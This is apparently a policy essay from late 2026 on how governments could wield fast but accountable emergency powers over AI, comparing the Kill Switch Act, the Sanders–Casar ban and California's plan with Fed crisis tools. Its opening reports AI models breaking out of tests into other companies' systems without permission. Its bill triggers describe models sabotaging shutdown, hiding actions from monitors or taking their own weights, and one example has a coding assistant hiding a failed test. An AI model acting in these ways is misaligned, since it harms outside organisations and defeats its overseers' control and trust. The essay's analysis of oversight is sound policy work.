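### How governments found out about the accidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the intrusion as inadvertent and autonomous, meaning nobody had told the models to do it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by early August OpenAI had published an account of how its agents had coordinated. Meta disclosed a testing accident of its own. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

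In all these cases, most of what the public knows comes from the companies whose models misbehaved. Those companies deserve some credit for publishing it, but they also chose when to publish and how much to tell.

No one seems to have been seriously hurt in these incidents, and companies would probably report a disaster faster. But small failures are the best warning a government is likely to get. LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers voluntary reporting insufficient and wants compulsory reports and the power to investigate. The Fed similarly knew too little about AIG, which it did not supervise, and as a result the rescue was much larger than it had expected.

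### What slowed ministers down in RAND's exercises

The best evidence on how European governments might react comes from exercises that RAND Europe ran with the AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers.

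In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed and funded its developer. Ministers had a motive to hesitate, because acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second half, a competitor's model appeared with the same abilities, few safeguards and freely available weights. The government lost whatever leverage it had gained over FlowGPT's developer, because attackers could switch models.

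The players lost time at the start debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine security problem, because nobody had agreed on a threshold. They did not know which critical systems were most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was, and negotiations with other countries moved too slowly to help.

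All three groups played the same scenario, which RAND wrote to raise hard questions, so they unsurprisingly struggled with the same ones. The exercises do not show how often real ministers would stall. Still, most of the delays came from missing information and undecided questions, which a government can deal with in advance with little effort. But in the second half of the scenario, even a clear legal power to shut down FlowGPT would not have stopped the attacks.

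### If the emergency is a bank run

The agencies that responded to the 2008 crisis would also have to respond if AI caused an emergency in the financial system. Fed governor Michael Barr described how this could happen in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports his concerns that traders who rely on AI might all sell at once, that rogue AI agents might exploit flaws in banks' software, and that even well-behaved agents could speed up a bank run by moving their owners' deposits. Of the people the Fed consulted for its latest stability report, 87% named AI as a risk.

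Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, warned bank regulators in June that they were not prepared for "an agentic AI bank run", according to Banking Dive. He thought that with such agents Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds. That is probably an exaggeration for now, because the Fed's main system for large payments closes at weekends and banks can delay suspicious transfers. But in 2023 officials had from Friday morning to Sunday evening to decide whether to protect the bank's depositors. In a much faster run, they would have to rely on what was already in place, such as deposit insurance and collateral that banks had pledged to the Fed.

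The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, spoke in San Francisco on the same day as Barr. He said that staff had begun to model scenarios, which he called illustrative, and were thinking especially about attacks on critical infrastructure (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). He also raised the possibility of mass unemployment and disappointing returns on AI investment. Like the Treasury's "Break the Glass" memo, these scenarios are useful groundwork, but they do not settle who would lend what to whom in an emergency.

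A collapse in AI investment could also set off a more familiar kind of crisis. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), Barr said that AI companies' off-balance-sheet obligations had passed $3 trillion and were growing faster than their recorded debt. He added that complicated financing could make it hard to tell who would bear the losses, which was also a problem with mortgage bonds in 2007. The Fed could lend to banks and support whole markets, as it did in 2020, but it could not rescue an individual AI company, because Dodd-Frank forbids loans designed for one firm. The FDIC can wind up large non-banks only if they are financial companies, so a failing AI developer would go through ordinary bankruptcy even if hospitals and banks depended on its models.

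## How could emergency powers over AI be both fast and accountable?

By late 2026 American politicians had proposed three plans to replace export letters and voluntary promises with powers designed for AI, but none has become law. A bill in the House of Representatives would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down a model after a serious incident. California's governor wants a similar power for the state. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan would make developers get permission before they build or release advanced models.

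### Three plans

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has the most detailed emergency procedure. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' intrusion into Hugging Face. It would let DHS act after any of four kinds of incident, provided that the incident happens outside structured testing:

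1. Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a model down.
2. A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
3. A model conceals an ability, an intention or an action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down.
4. People lose control of a model, for example because it pursues a goal nobody intended or gains access to its own weights without permission.

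The Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their consent. The order must be proportionate to the incident and could range from suspending a few accounts to a complete shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has obeyed. If it refuses, DHS can fine it up to $20 million a day.

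A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which stays in force meanwhile. The request fails automatically if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order has no expiry date.

In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, though by then his party will control the House and he will hold its fourth-highest leadership post there.

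Governor Gavin Newsom released California's recommendations on 18 November. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set safety standards for all developers, require independent testing from training through release, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

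Legislators would still have to define an emergency, choose who may declare one and decide how long an order lasts. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would bar California and other states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. But on 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a version that would leave stricter state laws in place.

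Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, unveiled the broadest plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 23 September. It would ban any AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, above that threshold.

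The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then need a charter from the department, and they would have to file plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

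Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the Sanders bill has not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. President Trump could veto it, and he told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

| Point | Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | Sanders–Casar bill |
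|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident | An emergency, which legislators would have to define | None needed for the pause; the law itself starts it |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | A state body, which legislators would have to choose | Congress at first, then the new department |
| What they may order | Anything from suspended accounts to a shutdown | Immediate shutdown; a cap on self-improvement | A pause in development; refusal of a charter or release |
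| How long it lasts | No limit | For legislators to decide | The ban is permanent; the pause lasts until the department is ready |
| Review | DHS itself, then an appeals court; report to Congress | For legislators to decide | Criminal trials for violators; ordinary court review of agency decisions |
| Status in December 2026 | In a House committee | No law yet; action promised for January | In a Senate committee; return planned for January |

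The Sanders bill is the hardest to compare with the Fed's emergency powers, because it relies mainly on permission in advance. A pause in development would not stop a model that hospitals were already using. The pause also has no fixed end date. A government that disliked AI could extend it by leaving posts in the department empty, and a government could also end it too early by declaring the department ready.

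### Triggers that are too late and too loose

The Kill Switch Act comes closest to Menon's idea of legible emergency powers, because its triggers, tools and reporting duties would be in the statute. It would be a clear improvement on the export letter to Anthropic, which relied on a disputed reading of a law about something else. But its triggers would sometimes be met too late, and at other times they would allow an order when there had been hardly any harm.

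Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill itself requires DHS to determine that an incident "has occurred". Suppose testers discover that a hosted model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. If nobody has used it that way and the model has hidden nothing, none of the bill's four triggers applies. Theft of a model's weights by humans is not a trigger either.

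The bill might not have covered the event that increased support for it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face intrusion began inside an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model. DHS could have replied that a test stops being structured once the model breaks into another company, but OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument against an order.

New models could also fall outside the bill because it covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular model, DHS could not act on a model released in June 2026 until at least January 2027, because the model earned nothing in 2025. DHS could fix this in its rules, since the bill requires it to update the definitions every year. Congress could fix it more safely by counting a company's total revenue from AI.

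The triggers are loose because only the one about unintended conduct sets a minimum amount of harm. A coding assistant that hides a failed test from a monitoring program has arguably concealed an action, so DHS could issue an order. The word "proportionate" should rule out a shutdown here, but the company would have to persuade DHS or a court of that after the order took effect.

The Sanders bill's definition of superintelligence is similarly unclear, and the penalty for violations is prison. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale match people across a broad range of tasks. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is much clearer, but it measures how much computation a company used to train a model, not whether the model is dangerous.

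### Which checks slow an order down?

Emergency powers in finance have several checks that the Kill Switch Act lacks. Most of these checks would not delay an order, because they apply only after officials have acted.

| Check | Example from finance | Kill Switch Act | Does it delay the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermajority vote | Five Fed governors for an emergency loan | One Secretary decides | Yes |
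| Second agency's consent | Treasury approval for Fed emergency programmes since 2010 | Consultation only | Yes |
| Expiry date | Britain's freeze on Landsbanki's assets, limited to 28 days without a vote in Parliament | None | No |
| Prompt report to legislators | Seven days after the Fed authorises emergency lending | Report required, with no deadline | No |
| Later disclosure | Names of Fed borrowers one year after a programme closes | None; the public cannot request companies' confidential information | No |
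| Independent inquiry | TARP's inspector general, the Congressional Oversight Panel and GAO | DHS checks compliance itself | No |

Congress could add the last four to the bill without slowing officials in an emergency. A report within seven days would be the simplest change. Disclosure needs more care than it did for bank loans, because a description of a model's flaw may still be useful to criminals a year later. DHS could publish its reasons and withhold the technical details, but let GAO read both. GAO would suit the inquiry better than the department's own inspector general, because GAO answers to Congress, while the president can remove inspectors general, as President Trump did with more than a dozen in one night in January 2025.

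An expiry date is especially important in the United States because Congress cannot cancel an emergency order by a vote of both houses alone. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such a vote has legal force only if it goes to the President for signature. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency Trump had declared on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. If an order expires on its own, Congress doesn't have to overcome a veto to end it, and a president who wants to keep it has to persuade Congress.

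Officials could try to evade an emergency order's expiry date by issuing a new order each time the old one lapsed. A law could require new evidence for each renewal, or allow only one renewal without a vote in Congress.

### Would emergency rule become normal?

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of catastrophic AI could make it normal for federal and state officials to invoke emergency powers before an emergency happens. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published the essay on its website a month before California released its recommendations.

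American history gives his warning some support. Every president since 1979 has renewed the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared during the hostage crisis in Iran, and dozens of others remain in force. On 2 December, Sanders used the same language in the Senate, declaring AI a national emergency. Gioino notes that this had no legal effect, since only a president can formally declare one.

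The Kill Switch Act requires an actual incident, which is the limit Frazier seems to want. That requirement also stops officials from acting on the pathogen discovery, when an early order would do the most good. Congress could allow orders on strong evidence of imminent harm and make them shorter and milder than those that follow an actual incident. Officials would then have less to gain from exaggerating a danger, though they could still do so to get orders lasting a few days at a time.

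A president could also use the power against a company he disliked. Some people suspected that a grudge was behind the June order against Anthropic, and the DHS Secretary is no more independent of the President than the Commerce Secretary. The best reply is that officials can already target a company this way, with no AI-specific trigger and very little judicial review. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company could at least ask a court to decide whether a listed incident had occurred.

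That reply assumes officials would use the new law. The bill does not stop Commerce from sending another export letter when the facts do not fit the four triggers. Congress could make the new procedure the only lawful way to shut down a model inside the United States, but such clauses do not always work. In a 1978 law, Congress declared that law and related statutes the exclusive means of domestic wiretapping for intelligence, but the Bush administration ordered wiretaps outside it after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

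### Who would hold the switch?

Capture by AI companies is a less visible danger than political misuse, because it mostly leads officials to do nothing. The Kill Switch Act would give the work to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a part of DHS that helps protect computer networks and critical infrastructure. The agency lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. It would probably depend on a developer's engineers to explain what a model was doing, and some of its experts would expect to work for an AI company later. Lobbyists could also try to influence the yearly review of which companies the law covers.

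Companies might also want officials to act against a competitor. Amazon, whose tip reportedly led to the June order, sells its own models. The tip may have been sincere, but officials still need a way to check such tips.

California's plan for independent testing is the strongest answer to this problem, because officials would know something about a model before its developer or a rival told them it was dangerous, much as the Fed already knew its ordinary borrowers. Congress could also ban the relevant officials from owning shares in AI companies and make them record every contact with those companies during an emergency. The ban should allow few waivers, given the New York Fed's embarrassment over its chairman's Goldman Sachs shares.

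After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President could probably dismiss the leaders of any new federal commission as easily as the head of the cabinet department Sanders wants. That makes requiring a second agency's consent a weaker check. The Fed can refuse the President, but if DHS needed consent from Commerce, the President could direct both departments.

Some people would not regret this. An order that cuts off hospitals to protect bank customers determines who bears a loss, and Tucker's conditions for delegation would leave such choices to elected politicians. On this view, the President should be responsible for the order, and independence matters mainly for establishing the facts. A separate body of testers could publish its view on whether a trigger had been met. The President could dismiss the testers, though voters would see it, and if he ignored their view he would have to explain why.

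A federal judge is the one official who could rule on an order without fear of dismissal. Dodd-Frank already gives a judge a similar role when the government takes over a failing financial company. An AI law could let an order take effect immediately but make it lapse after three days unless a judge found enough evidence that a trigger had occurred. Judges would not need to understand the model in depth, since they approve search warrants on limited evidence every day. But they might approve almost everything. The secret court that authorises intelligence wiretaps granted more than 99% of the government's applications for decades.

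California's legislature could protect a regulator from dismissal by the governor, because *Slaughter* does not cover state officials. But a state regulator would have no intelligence agencies to help it identify an attacker, and its order to a company in San Francisco could cut off users worldwide.

### Rules that act before people can

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that even a well-designed committee could be too slow in a financial crisis driven by AI. Central banks prefer to decide on a rescue after they have seen what is happening. If trading programs can turn market losses into a collapse within minutes, there may be no time to wait. They therefore suggest lending facilities that open automatically, under rules the central bank has published in advance.

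They think such rules could also prevent some crises, though they accept that a badly designed rule would let traders profit at the public's expense. Suppose a bond trades at $100, and many AI programs would sell it if they predicted that the others would push the price below $90. If the programs all account for the central bank's promise to buy automatically at $95, they have no basis for predicting a fall below $90, and the rush to sell may never start. The central bank might not have to buy anything. But if the rule were badly designed, traders could, for instance, profit by taking risks that only the central bank's promise made safe.

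The point about speed applies to other AI emergencies, but the point about expectations mostly does not, because a promise cannot stop a runaway model. Automatic rules would have to physically or digitally cut something off, which would make false alarms disruptive.

Suppose regulators monitor 50 widely used AI systems, and an automatic trigger goes off by mistake on 0.1% of days for each. That sounds reliable, but it means about 18 false alarms a year. If a real emergency happens once every five years, only about one alarm in 90 is real. The cost then depends almost entirely on what the trigger does:

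| Automatic response | Cost of each false alarm | Cost over five years | Worthwhile if it prevents damage of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the system for an hour | $2 million | About $180 million | About $180 million |
| Shut the system down for a day | $100 million | About $9 billion | About $9 billion |

Requiring two warning signs at once would make false alarms much rarer if the signs were independent. With the same error rate for each, a false alarm would come about once in 55 years. But the signs would seldom be independent, because one faulty software update could set off both. The requirement would also miss some real emergencies, which would show only one sign.

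TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes the concern that shutting down a model could disrupt businesses that use it. Under the Kill Switch Act, DHS must consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version, but it need not take any of them. An automatic rule should probably be limited to steps like these, with people deciding on anything longer or more drastic.

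Automatic rules can also cause the behaviour they are meant to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. As prices approached the limit, investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. The markets closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule that week. Someone who knew exactly what would trip an AI trigger could set it off on purpose to disrupt hospitals.

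Automatic emergency rules make accountability harder, even though legislators can debate them calmly long before anyone has to use them. Congress had to consider the three-page TARP proposal in the middle of the crisis. But legislators would probably have to leave the exact technical thresholds to an agency and keep some of them secret. The public could then judge a threshold only after it had triggered a shutdown in a real emergency, failed to trigger one, or shut down a hospital's system by mistake.

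### Seventy-two hours under a section 13(3) for AI

A worked example shows where the choice between speed and accountability is unavoidable. Imagine that Congress has created a seven-member AI Emergency Board with this power, modelled on the amended section 13(3):

*In unusual and exigent circumstances, the Board may order a developer to restrict a model, on any terms the Board prescribes. At least five members must vote for the order, and the Commerce Secretary must approve it. The Board must have evidence that the developer cannot contain the danger itself. It must report to two committees of Congress within seven days.*

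On a Friday evening, staff at an AI company notice that agents running on its newest model have moved customers' money to unknown accounts. Sixty hospitals use the same model to order drugs and assign beds. The figures below show the actual losses, which double every six hours until somebody stops the payments. The Board learns these figures only later, because many victims do not check their accounts until Monday.

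| Hour | What happens | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company notices the first thefts and suspends the affected accounts | $4 million |
| 4 | It calls the Board | $6 million |
| 8 | Four members vote to block payments by all agents using the model; the other three are out of reach | $10 million |
| 14 | A fifth member lands and votes yes; the Commerce Secretary approves; payments stop | $20 million |
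| 30 | Engineers find the same fault in hospital drug orders, and copies of the model on rented servers; the Board orders a shutdown with four hours' notice | $20 million |
| 34 | The company switches the model off; two hospitals without a working substitute turn ambulances away | $20 million |
| 50 | The company says it has repaired the model and asks a court to lift the order | $20 million |
| 72 | The court has not ruled, and the report to Congress is not due for more than four days | $20 million |

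Waiting for the fifth vote costs $10 million. Congress could avoid the wait by letting the available members act if they all agree, as the Fed did for Bear Stearns, or by letting the chair alone block payments for 24 hours. Under either change, fewer officials would have to agree before disrupting thousands of businesses, which is easier to accept if the measure is narrow and limited to one day.

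The vague trigger creates a harder conflict. At hour 8 the Board's staff see a 30% chance that the model is at fault and a 70% chance that thieves have stolen some passwords. If it was thieves, suspending the affected accounts was enough. The Board can call this situation "unusual and exigent" and act. The Kill Switch Act's damage trigger requires $100 million in losses, which would not be reached until about hour 28, and officials would not know it even then. Officials could use the Act's loss-of-control trigger sooner, but only by claiming to be more certain of the cause than they were.

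Whether the early order is wise depends on how drastic it is. Suppose the Board can act at hour 14, when losses are $20 million, or wait until hour 28, when they would be $100 million. If the model is at fault, acting early saves $80 million. The chance of that is 30%, so the expected saving is $24 million. Blocking payments costs customers $1 million an hour, or $14 million over the 14 hours. There is a 70% chance that this money is wasted, so the expected cost is about $10 million, which is less than the expected saving and makes the block worthwhile.

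A complete shutdown would cost $5 million an hour, so the expected waste would be $49 million, before counting any harm to patients. On these figures, the Board should block payments even on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before it shuts the model down. A law could set a low standard of proof for narrow, short orders and a higher one for shutdowns. The clause modelled on section 13(3) sets the same standard for both.

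The Commerce Secretary can approve the order in one telephone call but can also block it. If the Secretary had refused at hour 14 as a favour to the company, payments would have continued, and the clause would not have required anyone to tell Congress. Section 13(3) has the same gap, since the Fed must report the loans it makes but not the ones it refuses. The argument over Lehman might have been shorter if the law had required officials to write down their reasons that weekend. An AI law could require the Board to report refusals as well as orders, which would not delay the response.

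Hospitals need to hear about the fault by hour 30, but a detailed public warning could teach other criminals how to exploit it. The Board can tell every user which functions will stop and when, and give the evidence in confidence to the leaders of the two committees. Users still get more than Anthropic's customers did in June, but the public has to trust those leaders for a while.

The emergency may be over by hour 72, but the clause sets no expiry date for the order, so the company cannot restart the model until the Board or a court agrees. If the order expired at hour 72, the Board would have to examine the repair and vote again to keep the model offline. But if the repair had failed and too few members could be reached for a vote that Monday evening, the model would return to service with the fault still in it. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the renewal vote a day before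 the order expired.
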